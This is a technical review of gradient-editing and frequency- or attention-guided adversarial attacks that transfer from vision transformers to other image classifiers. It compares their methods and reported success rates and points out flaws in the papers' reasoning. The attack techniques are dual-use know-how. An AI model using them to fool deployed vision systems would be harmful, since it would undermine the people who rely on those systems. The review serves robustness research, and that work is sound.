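*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* introduced PNA in 2021. It computes the attention map normally in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, which sets $dA$ to zero.

Suppose the class token attends to two patches with weights 0.88 and 0.12, and their values are 1 and 0, so the output is 0.88. An attacker could raise the output by increasing the first patch's value (derivative 0.88) or its attention score (derivative 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11). PNA uses only the gradient through the value and ignores the one through the attention score.

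The paper argues that attention weights are highly specific to each model and that they tie the patches of a perturbation together. It cites earlier work in which perturbations with stronger internal interactions tended to transfer worse.

To test this, the researchers divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and ran I-FGSM with every combination of groups blocked or open. On 2,000 images, the attack success rate on other transformers fell as more groups stayed open, from 42.5% with all three blocked to 29.9% with none.

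The full attack has two more components. At each step, PatchOut perturbs only 130 of the 196 patches, chosen at random, much as dropout disables random units when training a network. An extra term in the loss rewards a larger L2 distance from the original image. The paper tested the components separately with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. These are average success rates in percent.

| Added to I-FGSM | Other transformers | Ordinary CNNs |
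|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| L2 term | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 |

(The paper gives the baseline on transformers as 27.0% here and 29.9% in the experiment with groups of layers.)

PNA helps most, gaining 8.1 points on CNNs, but the L2 term gained 5.9 only by pushing the image further from the original, which has nothing to do with attention. If blocking the gradient through the attention weights also makes the gradient signs more consistent from step to step, some of PNA's gain may, as with momentum, come from a larger perturbation rather than a less model-specific one.

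The full attack fooled four CNNs 42.6% of the time on average across four transformer surrogates, compared with 35.6% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum raised the full attack's average to 48.8%.

### Deleting extreme token gradients

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the overfitting to a few tokens with unusually large gradients. It argues that VMI-FGSM lowers the variance of the gradient at the input, but that the variance inside the network stays high. It considers extreme gradients there unstable and specific to the surrogate.

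Their method, TGR, edits the gradient at three places in every block:

1. It multiplies the gradient by a scaling factor, which is 0.25 for the attention map and the MLP and 0.75 for the layer that computes queries, keys and values.
2. In each channel, it finds the $k$ tokens with the highest gradients and the $k$ with the lowest, where $k$ is normally 1.
3. It sets those gradients to zero. An entry in the attention map belongs to a pair of tokens, so there TGR deletes the entry's whole row and column.

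The edited gradient then continues down to the block below. Here is one channel of an MLP with five tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 2 | −1 | 8 | 1 | −6 | 20.560 |
| After scaling by 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 1.285 |
| After deleting the extremes | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.065 |

Tokens 3 and 5 now receive nothing through this channel, though they still receive gradient through other channels and the residual route. (The example ranks tokens by signed value. The paper refers to the gradient's "magnitude", but the smallest magnitude here is 1, and deleting that would barely affect the variance.)

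The paper's main evidence is a measurement on 100 images with ViT-B/16, where the average gradient variance was 38.7 with MI-FGSM, 19.1 with VMI-FGSM and 4.4 with TGR. However, scaling alone cuts the variance by a factor of 16 without changing the tokens' gradients relative to each other. Some of TGR's reduction must therefore come from the scaling, and that part is not evidence about extreme tokens.

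Lower variance also didn't reliably improve transfer. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on four CNNs: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. CaiT-S/24 is a deeper transformer than ViT-B/16.

| Attack | From ViT-B/16 | From PiT-B | From CaiT-S/24 | From Visformer-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.0 | 32.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.3 | 44.2 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
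| PNA | 38.8 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| TGR | 42.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 62.2 |

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR had less than a quarter of VMI-FGSM's gradient variance but did only 1.4 points better on CNNs. VMI-FGSM doesn't edit the backward pass, but it needs 21 times as many gradients as TGR.

The largest gains came from PiT and Visformer, which both use design features from CNNs. If attention were the main cause of overfitting, the plainer transformers should have gained the most. PiT and Visformer may be better surrogates for attacking CNNs once an attack uses them well.

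Zhang and colleagues also applied TGR to one component at a time on ViT-B/16. The baseline on CNNs was 29.0%, which rose to 30.0% with TGR on the MLP alone, 33.7% on the queries, keys and values, and 38.1% on the attention map. This is consistent with PNA's focus on the attention map. But blocking the attention map's gradient completely, as PNA does, gave 38.8%, so the extreme entries are probably not the only harmful ones. If they were, TGR should have done better than a complete block, because it deletes them and keeps a quarter of the rest.

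In another test, deletion did improve transfer beyond scaling alone. Transfer rose when Zhang and colleagues increased $k$ from 0 (scaling only) to 1, but declined beyond $k = 3$. The experiment doesn't show that the deleted tokens had to be the extreme ones. The natural comparison would be to delete two random tokens per channel, about 1% of the tokens.

The problem also affects surrogates without attention, such as the 152-layer ResNet. Applying TGR to that network's feature maps raised the attack success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 50.8% with MI-FGSM to 67.6%.

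### Are the mild gradients to blame instead?

In *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite. They attribute the attack's strength to large gradients and the overfitting mainly to relatively small ones, which they call mild.

GNS works on the gradients of the queries, keys and values. It computes the average absolute gradient $\mu_l$ in each channel, then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those averages. A channel counts as mild if $\mu_l < \mu + u\sigma$, with $u$ normally set to 1. GNS then rescales the mild channels:

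$$g_l \leftarrow g_l \cdot \tanh\left(\left|\frac{g_l - \mu}{\sigma}\right|\right)$$

With $u = 1$, most channels are mild, about 84% if the averages follow a normal distribution. The formula also suppresses typical gradients more than tiny ones. For example, if $\mu$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a gradient of 1 is reduced to zero, a gradient of 0.5 keeps 76% of its size and a gradient of 0.1 keeps 95%.

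With sign steps, the update is the same size however small the gradient is. This conflicts with part of the reasoning behind GNS, which is that small gradients produce small update steps, and that these make the attack too sensitive to fine details.

The direct evidence is an experiment that removed either the mild or the extreme channels. Removing the mild ones gave higher success at every value of $u$ tested on ViT-B/16, but on CaiT-S/24 all the plotted averages lie within two points of each other. The result doesn't necessarily contradict TGR, because "extreme" means different things in the two papers. TGR deletes two tokens in each channel, while this experiment removed whole channels, including those with the strongest signal, so it may show only that an attack needs its strongest channels.

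Zhu and colleagues combine GNS with High-Frequency Adaptation (HFA), which changes the inputs rather than the backward pass. HFA converts the image into frequencies and multiplies them by random noise and by a mask that rises from 0.25 at the lowest frequencies to 1 at the highest. It then converts the result back into an image, and averages the gradients of 20 such copies. In their ablation with ViT-B/16, the average success rate on four CNNs was 30.4% with neither method, 49.4% with GNS alone, 52.2% with HFA alone and 63.4% with both.

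In the same paper, TGR averaged 50.6% on those four CNNs, about the same as GNS alone. Across all 15 models tested, including the surrogate, TGR averaged 62.6% and GNS alone 62.5%. Although the two methods are built on opposite diagnoses, both weaken the gradient through attention relative to the residual route, which may matter more than which individual gradients they pick out.

### Rescaling instead of deleting

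ATT, from NeurIPS 2024, starts from an objection to TGR. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, argue that the largest token gradient may well correspond to an important feature, which the attack loses if it sets that gradient to zero. ATT shrinks it instead, by the factor

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_\ell / \Phi_{\ell+1}}\right)$$

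where $\Phi_\ell$ is the variance of the token gradients in layer $\ell$. The usual settings are $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. In the five-token example, before any other scaling, a factor of 0.5 would turn the 8 into a 4 and leave the rest alone. The variance would fall from 20.56 to 11.6, and token 3 would still push the pixels in its original direction.

The square-root term is meant to smooth the variance from layer to layer, but at these settings it has little effect. If the variance quadruples from one layer to the next, the factor drops from 0.50 to 0.49. Ming and colleagues found that larger values of $\lambda$ smoothed the variance more but didn't always improve transfer. They prove that shrinking the largest gradient lowers the variance, but acknowledge that the link between lower variance and better transfer has no theoretical support.

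ATT also blocks the gradient through the attention weights in deep layers, on the premise that attention is more model-specific there than in shallow layers. This made little difference to average success, which stayed within about one point on ViT-B/16 and within two on CaiT-S/24 however many layers ATT blocked. On Visformer, ATT did best with no layers blocked. PNA gained much more from blocking attention, but it started from an unedited gradient, whereas ATT has already weakened the attention gradient in every layer before it blocks the deep ones.

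Its last component replaces PatchOut's random choice of patches. ATT scores each patch's importance from 0 to 1 using features and gradients from a late layer, and drops unimportant patches more often as the attack proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$, a patch with importance $c$ has the adjusted score

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1 - c)$$

and, leaving out two tuning constants, that score is its chance of being kept. With ten steps, a patch of importance 0.4 has a 94% chance at the first step and a 40% chance at the last.

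Without patch dropping, ATT's average success rate on the same four CNNs was 49.8% with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, 75.3% with PiT-B, 68.2% with CaiT-S/24 and 77.1% with Visformer-S. These averages are 7 to 15 points above TGR's. Random PatchOut changed them by between −0.1 and 3.8 points. The guided version raised them more, to 54.1%, 78.0%, 75.4% and 84.4%.

These results don't settle whether halving the largest gradient is better than deleting it, because ATT differs from TGR in other ways. Ming and colleagues tuned ATT's scaling factors for each surrogate and chose the number of blocked layers that gave the best attack success rate. TGR used the same factors for all four. A fair test would run ATT with $\gamma = 0$ and everything else unchanged. TGR's experiment with $k$ is consistent with either answer, since deleting one token at each extreme helped but deleting many hurt.

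The MLP also matters more in ATT's ablation than it did in TGR's. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the success rate on CNNs was 39.5% when only the MLP was edited and 43.3% when only the attention map was. With CaiT-S/24, editing the MLP did slightly better, at 62.0% compared with 61.7%. The baselines match plain MI-FGSM, so some of the gains over them may come from patch dropping, but the comparison between components should still be fair.

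### Favouring the short routes

Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) adds gradient paths instead of removing them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, scaled down the gradient of each component of a ViT in turn and found that the residual connections had the greatest influence on transfer. They then added virtual connections that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs directly to earlier blocks. These connections exist only in the backward pass, so they don't change the surrogate's predictions. The paper reports that VDC improves transfer over earlier methods by 7.2% from ViTs to CNNs and by 8.2% between ViTs.

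SGM is the simplest edit of all. Its inventors designed it for ResNets in 2020, and Wang and colleagues extended it to ViTs by multiplying the gradient by a constant $\gamma$ whenever it passes through attention or an MLP:

$$h_{\ell-1} = h_\ell\left(I + \gamma B_{att} + \gamma B_{mlp} + \gamma^2 B_{mlp} B_{att}\right)$$

With the $\gamma = 0.6$ they used, a route through both parts of a block keeps 36% of its weight, and a route through all 24 parts of a 12-block ViT keeps about five millionths. SGM reduces a route's weight based only on its length, whether its gradients are extreme or mild.

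Wang and colleagues cut individual routes in the last block of ViT-B to see which mattered, then tested the perturbations on VGG-19, using 5,000 images and no momentum. Cutting attention helped more than cutting the MLP, and cutting both helped most, but only by 2.3 points over the baseline. When they skipped the last two residual modules of ResNet-18, success on VGG-19 rose by 9.6 points, from 52.5% to 62.1%.

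The full method shows the same difference. The table gives average success in percent on six CNNs (VGG-16, VGG-19, DenseNet-201, SENet-154, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2).

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.4 | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 15.8 |

The average leaves out ResNet-152, where SGM's reported success from ResNet-50 jumps from 54.5% to 99.98%, probably because of an error.

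SGM therefore helps ResNet-50 about five times as much as ViT-B in points, and about twice as much relative to the baseline. Whatever makes the longer routes transfer badly also affects ResNets, and in this experiment it affects them more.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to SGM. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* weakened only the MLP gradient when combining SGM with its own attack. In the TGR paper, which followed that paper's protocol, SGM averaged 27.8% on CNNs with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, slightly below MI-FGSM's 29.0%, though it beat MI-FGSM by 12 points with PiT-B as the surrogate. If SGM also left attention gradients unchanged there, these results fit the later finding by Wang and colleagues that transfer is highly sensitive to how much the attack weakens those gradients.

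Wang and colleagues also prove that SGM points the perturbation further away from the distribution of the training data, but only for a single residual block with two inputs and a one-step attack. The proof is therefore little evidence of how SGM behaves in a 12-block transformer.

### Does a better attack identify the faulty path?

Blocking a path may improve transfer for reasons other than removing a signal specific to the surrogate, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the path carried such a signal.

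The edits matter because they change the balance between routes. Smaller gradients alone can't explain the gains, since the attacks use only the gradient's signs and halving the entire gradient would change none of them. Suppose the short routes contribute +2 at some pixel and the attention-heavy routes contribute −3. The total is −1, so the attack lowers the pixel's value. If the attack scales the attention-heavy routes by 0.25, the total becomes +1.25 and the attack raises the value instead.

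Randomness can't explain most of the gains either. PNA, TGR, GNS and SGM are deterministic. PatchOut uses random selection, but adding it to MI-FGSM raised the success rate on CNNs by less than one percentage point when the surrogate was PiT-B or CaiT-S/24, and by at most five points with the other two surrogates.

Perturbation size is harder to rule out, because an edit that makes the gradient signs more consistent will push more pixels to the limit. The L2 term in the PNA experiments shows that size could matter. Comparing the L2 norms of the finished perturbations with and without each edit would help settle the question, but the published work doesn't seem to include this comparison.

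White-box success is close to 100% with and without the edits, so it can't be used to tell whether they remove signal that works only on the surrogate. The surrogate's loss would be more informative. If the edits do remove such signal, that loss should rise more slowly while the loss on other models rises faster. A researcher with access to all the models could also compute the part of the surrogate's gradient that arrives by each route and compare its direction with that of the target's gradient. If a route carried mostly surrogate-specific signal, the two directions would have little in common.

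The signal that PNA and TGR weaken in the attention gradients seems to be specific to the individual network rather than to the transformer architecture. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, PNA raised average success by 12.9 points on seven other transformers and by 9.8 on the four CNNs, and TGR raised it by 19.9 and 13.7. Both methods helped more on the transformers, whereas they should have hurt transfer there if the attention gradients carried a signal common to transformers but useless against CNNs.

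The best support for the overfitting account comes from combining these edits with varied inputs. GNS added 11 points on CNNs to an attack that already averaged over 20 altered copies of the image. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B as the surrogate, SGM raised the average success rate of SIA, which already varies its inputs, from 34.1% to 42.5% on seven CNNs. The edits evidently remove something that averaging over inputs does not, as expected if part of the gradient is specific to the network and the same across inputs.

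Varying the inputs still worked better than editing the gradients in that comparison. SIA without any edit scored more than twice TGR's average of 16.1%. TGR fooled Inception-v4 11.2% of the time there, compared with 42.3% in the paper that introduced it, so differences between attacks within one experiment mean more than the absolute figures. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests TGR under shared settings. Stale momentum could also contribute to the shortfall, since the edits change each gradient but not how long it stays in the momentum.

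## Can attention or image frequency guide the attack?

The backward-pass edits try to remove what is peculiar to the surrogate. Another group of attacks tries to steer the perturbation towards features that other networks share with it. They rest on two hypotheses:

- **Shared attention:** the parts of an image that matter to the surrogate also matter to other models, so an attack should target them.
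- **Low frequency:** smooth perturbations transfer better than fine noise because they depend less on the grid of patches into which a ViT cuts the image.

Attacks guided by attention or image frequency often beat MI-FGSM by a wide margin, but they also weaken the attention gradients, vary the input or change the loss. Smoothing has the most direct support, since a stronger blur during the attack raised success on adversarially trained CNNs by about 10 points. The evidence for following the surrogate's attention is much weaker.

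### Why these features might transfer

Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, an accurate classifier of any architecture should rely mainly on the dog. Guo, Li and colleagues start from this idea in *MixCam-attack* and state that different models focus on similar regions of the same image. ATT's guided patch dropping is based on the same assumption.

These attacks update each pixel using only the sign of the momentum, so a larger gradient on the dog doesn't put more of the perturbation there. To have an effect, the guidance has to change that sign at some pixels. Scaling token gradients inside a ViT block, as TGR and ATT do, can change it.

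Frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Gradual shading is low-frequency, while a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is high-frequency. ViT-B/16 first embeds each 16 by 16 pixel patch separately, so its gradient can change abruptly at patch borders, which have no role in a CNN. High-frequency patterns are also sensitive to position. If a row of alternating +1 and −1 values shifts by one pixel, every value changes sign. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels still has a correlation of 0.98 with the original after the same shift.

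Using image frequency to guide attacks predates the attacks on ViTs. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), early studies found that restricting perturbations to low frequencies was enough to improve transfer.

### TESSER: token norms and a blur

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) combines both ideas with ordinary momentum. The attack first weakens gradients during the backward pass, much as ATT does. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, it multiplies the gradient by 0.45 in the attention map, 0.5 in the layer that computes queries, keys and values (QKV), and 0.7 in the MLP. It also blocks the attention map's gradient in the deepest layers.

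It then scales each token's gradient by an estimate of the token's importance. The estimate is the length of the token's vector $z_i$, rescaled so that the shortest token scores 0 and the longest scores 1:

$$\hat\alpha_i = \frac{\|z_i\|_2 - \min_j \|z_j\|_2}{\max_j \|z_j\|_2 - \min_j \|z_j\|_2}, \qquad s_i = \gamma_{base} + \lambda\,(1 - \hat\alpha_i)$$

The attack multiplies the token's gradient by $s_i$. Guesmi and Shafique intend this to preserve the gradients of important tokens and suppress the rest, but the formula does the opposite. With their settings for attention in ViT-B/16 ($\gamma_{base} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$), the longest token gets a factor of 0.5 and the shortest gets 0.9. The main text, appendix and pseudocode give the same formula. If the code follows it too, TESSER succeeds while weakening the gradients that should matter most under the shared-attention hypothesis.

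The paper includes a theorem that the scaling brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. The proof requires important tokens to get the larger scaling factor, but the formula doesn't give it to them. The proof also assumes that gradients at important tokens agree better across models, which is most of what the theorem needs to prove.

The other component smooths the perturbation. TESSER doesn't add a penalty for high-frequency noise to the loss. Instead, it feeds the surrogate a blurred copy of the image at each step, $u = \mathcal{G}_\sigma(x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\sigma$ the width of the Gaussian blur. By the chain rule, the gradient at the unblurred image is

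$$\nabla_\delta J = \mathcal{G}_\sigma^\top\, \nabla_u J(u, y)$$

so the gradient passes through the blur as well. With a 3 by 3 kernel and $\sigma = 0.5$, the finest possible checkerboard in the gradient keeps about a third of its strength. At $\sigma = 0.7$ it keeps less than 3%, while a uniform area is unaffected at either setting. The sign step afterwards brings back some sharp edges, and the attack doesn't blur the finished image.

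In the example images, high frequencies made up 53–56% of the perturbation's energy under ATT and 45–47% under TESSER. With token scaling but no blur, the share was about 52–55%, so nearly all of the smoothing comes from the blur.

The table compares TESSER with ATT, without patch dropping, at the usual budget. It gives average success rates (%) on seven other transformers, four ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained CNNs, whose training included adversarial examples.

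| Surrogate | Transformers: ATT | Transformers: TESSER | CNNs: ATT | CNNs: TESSER | Adversarially trained: ATT | Adversarially trained: TESSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 49.8 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 46.6 |
| PiT-B | 85.9 | 90.1 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 68.2 | 73.9 | 50.2 | 54.9 |
| Visformer-S | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 41.1 | 55.7 |

On average, TESSER gains 4.6 points on transformers, 6.8 on ordinary CNNs and 9.7 on adversarially trained ones. The paper gives larger gains of 7.2 points on transformers and 10.9 on ordinary CNNs. The paper's transformer average for TESSER includes the surrogate itself, at 100%, but its average for ATT does not.

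With the guided patch dropping that Ming and colleagues tested, ATT overtakes TESSER against ordinary CNNs when the surrogate is CaiT-S/24 or Visformer-S, but remains about 5 points behind when it is ViT-B/16 or PiT-B. Adding random PatchOut to TESSER widens its lead with the latter two surrogates, to 10 points with ViT-B/16, but slightly lowers its success with CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. The two papers may have used different images, so small differences between their results mean little.

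TESSER is also faster than ATT, at 0.52 seconds per image with ViT-B/16 compared with 0.93.

### Which part of TESSER helps?

Guesmi and Shafique switched the token scaling on and off in each module. These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Modules with scaling | Transformers | CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| Attention map | 80.1 | 61.1 | 36.1 |
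| QKV | 72.7 | 54.1 | 29.5 |
| MLP | 71.9 | 59.0 | 36.0 |
| Attention map and QKV | 78.4 | 55.4 | 30.3 |
| Attention map and MLP | 83.3 | 70.9 | 52.0 |
| QKV and MLP | 81.2 | 66.3 | 39.9 |
| All three | 86.9 | 74.4 | 53.6 |

The total gain is smaller than it looks because the last row averages over all four surrogates, while the first row is almost identical to MI-FGSM's result from ViT-B/16 alone. Averaged over all four, MI-FGSM reaches 36.4% on the CNNs.

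The attention map contributes most on its own, and adding the MLP helps a lot. Adding QKV to the attention map alone makes every average worse, although adding it to the attention map and MLP together helps. The experiment doesn't show that token importance matters, because it doesn't separate the token-dependent factor from the uniform weakening that TESSER shares with ATT. Giving every token the same average factor would separate them.

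The blur experiment supports the low-frequency hypothesis more directly than the comparison with ATT does, because it changes only one setting, though it has no condition without blur. Raising the blur's $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increased average success across the four surrogates from 71.1% to 75.0% on ordinary CNNs and from 47.0% to 57.4% on adversarially trained ones. On transformers, success fell by up to two percentage points with three of the surrogates and rose by seven with Visformer-S.

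The gain is much larger on adversarially trained CNNs, which is a reason to report them separately. Wang and colleagues also note in their 2026 benchmark that success on ordinary models doesn't always match success on defended ones. Among TESSER's baselines, SGM and VMI-FGSM perform equally well on ordinary CNNs when PiT-B is the surrogate, but on adversarially trained CNNs, VMI-FGSM reaches 33.3% and SGM only 21.0%.

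### COGO: boosting the strong frequencies

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that ViTs trained on the same data all rely on low and middle frequencies, which carry shape and structure, but respond differently to high frequencies. Their attack, COGO, amplifies the low and middle frequencies in the forward pass, and in the backward pass it suppresses gradients that it classifies as specific to the surrogate.

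At each step, COGO adds random noise to the adversarial image and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then amplifies each coefficient according to its strength:

$$X' = X \cdot \left(1 + \gamma\, E(X)\right)$$

Here $X$ holds the coefficients, $E(X)$ their normalised absolute values and $\gamma$ the boost, usually 1. A photograph has most of its energy in the low frequencies, so the low-frequency coefficients grow most. COGO multiplies the result by a mask taken from HFA, converts it back to an image and gives that image to the surrogate.

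The mask may cancel much of the boost, because HFA's version of the mask cuts the lowest frequencies to a quarter of their strength. If COGO keeps that setting, the strongest low-frequency coefficient ends up at half its original size, while weak high-frequency coefficients hardly change. The surrogate would still receive an image with relatively weak low frequencies.

The suppression in the backward pass acts on the QKV layer and depends on the type of surrogate. For models with an efficiency-oriented design, such as Visformer, COGO samples pairs of channels and measures how similar their gradients are, using correlation and mutual information. It treats unusually similar pairs as redundant and reduces those channels' gradients, to no less than a tenth of their size. For models trained to need less data, such as DeiT, it reduces the gradients of extra tokens, such as one used for distillation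 (learning from another network's outputs), by the factor

$$c = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\|G_{extra}\|_2}{\|G_{primary}\|_2}\right)$$

where $G_{extra}$ and $G_{primary}$ are the gradients of the extra and the ordinary tokens. This factor always lies between 0.5 and 1, and it rises with the extra tokens' share of the gradient. If their gradient is negligible, COGO halves it, but if it is twice as large as the ordinary tokens' gradient, COGO keeps 88% of it. The extra tokens therefore lose least where they dominate.

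Neither rule compares the surrogate with another model. Two channels in a ViT can carry the same information because that information is useful to every network, so redundancy between them doesn't show that a gradient is specific to that ViT.

Gao and colleagues tested COGO at a budget of 8/255, half the usual size. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on four ordinary CNNs. GNS-HFA is the combined attack by Zhu and colleagues.

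| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | ATT | GNS-HFA | COGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 25.6 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| DeiT-B | 34.9 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 26.9 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Visformer-S | 27.6 | 54.1 | 67.3 | 69.0 |

COGO beats MI-FGSM by 19 to 41 points. Its lead over GNS-HFA, which emphasises high frequencies, is 7 points with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and 2 to 3 points with the others. If transfer depended mainly on shared low frequencies, GNS-HFA should trail COGO by more.

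In the ablation, average success on CNNs was 30.5% with neither component, 45.9% with gradient suppression alone, 56.2% with the frequency component alone and 63.7% with both. But the frequency component also adds the noise and the mask, and varied inputs improve transfer on their own, so its gain may not come from frequency alone.

A separate test of $\gamma$ with ViT-B/16 suggests that the boost contributes little. Average success on the CNNs was 41.1% at $\gamma = 0.1$, 44.6% at 1 and 38.9% at 1.5. The test also appears to include −0.1, which would slightly weaken the strong frequencies, with 43.7% success. A small change in either direction seems to work about as well as the default.

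### Do smooth perturbations suit every target?

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) compared models' performance on natural and adversarial images at different frequencies. The middle and high frequencies accounted for the performance gap in CNNs, while the low and middle frequencies made the attacks effective against ViTs. However, with three of TESSER's four surrogates, a stronger blur helped attacks against CNNs and hurt them against transformers, the opposite of what these findings would suggest.

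Both results could be right if CNNs are sensitive to fine patterns but a ViT's gradient supplies the wrong ones. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) measured a ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy of 1.75 in ResNet-50's gradient and 0.88 in ViT-B/16's. The ViT's gradient is smoother, so excess fine noise can't be what distinguishes ViT surrogates, though the content of that noise might still matter.

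Smoothing also seems to have a different effect on a CNN surrogate. In the Season experiments, TI-FGSM blurs the gradient before each step. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 66.6% on five CNNs, compared with 79.5% for MI-FGSM, and both scored 29.3% on ViT-B/16. TI-FGSM's kernel may be wider than TESSER's, which would make the drop on CNNs larger. Even so, fine detail in a ResNet's gradient appears to help against other CNNs.

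The patch grid could explain why a ViT's fine detail is less useful, but Visformer-S doesn't fit that explanation well. Its early layers are convolutional, so its gradient should follow a patch grid less closely than ViT-B/16's. Yet the stronger blur raised its attack success on ordinary CNNs by 4.5 points, compared with 3.1 for ViT-B/16. No experiment here varies only the patch grid.

### Attacking the attention itself

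A-SAGE, from Zheng, Li and Liu's *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026), tries to corrupt the surrogate's attention rather than assuming it is a good guide. The attack aims to make a ViT misclassify an image and also produce a misleading explanation of its decision. It adds two terms to the classification loss.

One term spreads the attention out. For token $i$ in one attention head, it uses the entropy of the attention weights:

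$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log_2 A_{ij}$$

A-SAGE raises the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over all tokens, heads and layers. Weights of 0.88 and 0.12 on two patches give an entropy of 0.53 bits, while equal weights on all 197 tokens of ViT-B/16 give 7.6 bits.

The other term uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the prediction to score how much each patch contributed to it. A-SAGE finds the most relevant patches in the clean image, then lowers their relevance and raises that of the others. The published algorithm takes 12 sign steps and uses no momentum.

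With CaiT-S as the surrogate, A-SAGE fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time and ResNet-50 49.7% of the time. Its results on CNNs depend heavily on the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent. DeiT-Dis is a version of DeiT-B trained with distillation.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50: MI-FGSM | ResNet-50: A-SAGE | ResNet-101: MI-FGSM | ResNet-101: A-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 35.0 | 21.6 | 24.2 | 17.1 |
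| ConViT-B | 39.9 | 27.3 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| DeiT-Dis | 38.6 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| CaiT-S | 34.8 | 49.7 | 20.1 | 41.2 |

A-SAGE does worse than plain momentum on both CNNs when ViT-B/16 is the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/16's attention is already diffuse, which leaves less for the attack to disrupt.

A-SAGE's 79.4% on ViT-B looks impressive mainly because the baselines are so low. In the same experiment, MI-FGSM from CaiT-S fooled ViT-B only 14.8% of the time and PNA 15.8%. Guesmi and Shafique report much higher rates from CaiT-S/24 to ViT-B/16, with 70.9% for MI-FGSM and 82.4% for PNA. Different images or pretrained weights could explain the discrepancy, but A-SAGE's figure would be unremarkable next to those results.

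The ablation gives better evidence because it compares A-SAGE only with versions of itself. With DeiT-Dis as the surrogate, average success on the two ResNets was 30.6% with neither the entropy term nor the LRP term, 36.5% with only the entropy term, 36.9% with only the LRP term and 39.9% with both. Attacking a ViT's attention can therefore help against networks without attention layers. Scattering the attention may just damage features of the object that a ResNet also uses, so the result doesn't show that ViTs and ResNets focus on the same regions.

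*ALDA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guides the attack with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which highlight the regions whose features contribute most to a class score. It uses these regions to correct the image before computing the next gradient, much as NI-FGSM looks ahead along the momentum, and to create altered copies of the image that disrupt the network's focus. The reported average gain is about 3.6%, with an emphasis on defended targets. That average doesn't separate ViT surrogates from CNN surrogates, so it provides little evidence about whether attention is a good guide on a ViT.

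Li, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive momentum variance for attention-guided sparse adversarial attacks*, used a similar heatmap to choose which pixels to change. They reported better transfer than earlier attacks while changing only about half the pixels, but they did not report gains for ViTs specifically.

### Attacking the background instead

Season does nearly the opposite of what the shared-attention hypothesis implies. It splits the surrogate's gradient into a smooth part and a fine part and keeps a separate momentum for each. It directs the fine part towards the background and removes from it any component that points along the smooth part of the perturbation. Wang, Gao and Xu reason that CNNs are vulnerable to changes in texture anywhere in the image, whereas fooling a ViT requires a coherent change to the object's shape.

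To find the background, Season measures the size of the loss gradient at each pixel of the clean image. In the fine part, the 15% of pixels with the smallest gradients get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.7. The ablation used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,024 images. Success rates are in percent.

| Version of the attack | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 89.5 | 29.9 |
| Split gradient | 89.7 | 33.9 |
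| Split gradient with background weighting | 91.8 | 34.8 |
| Split gradient with overlap removed | 91.4 | 36.1 |
| Full Season | 93.2 | 35.1 |

Background weighting adds about 2 points on ResNet-101 whether or not the attack removes the overlap. On ViT-B/16, it adds one point in one case and subtracts one in the other.

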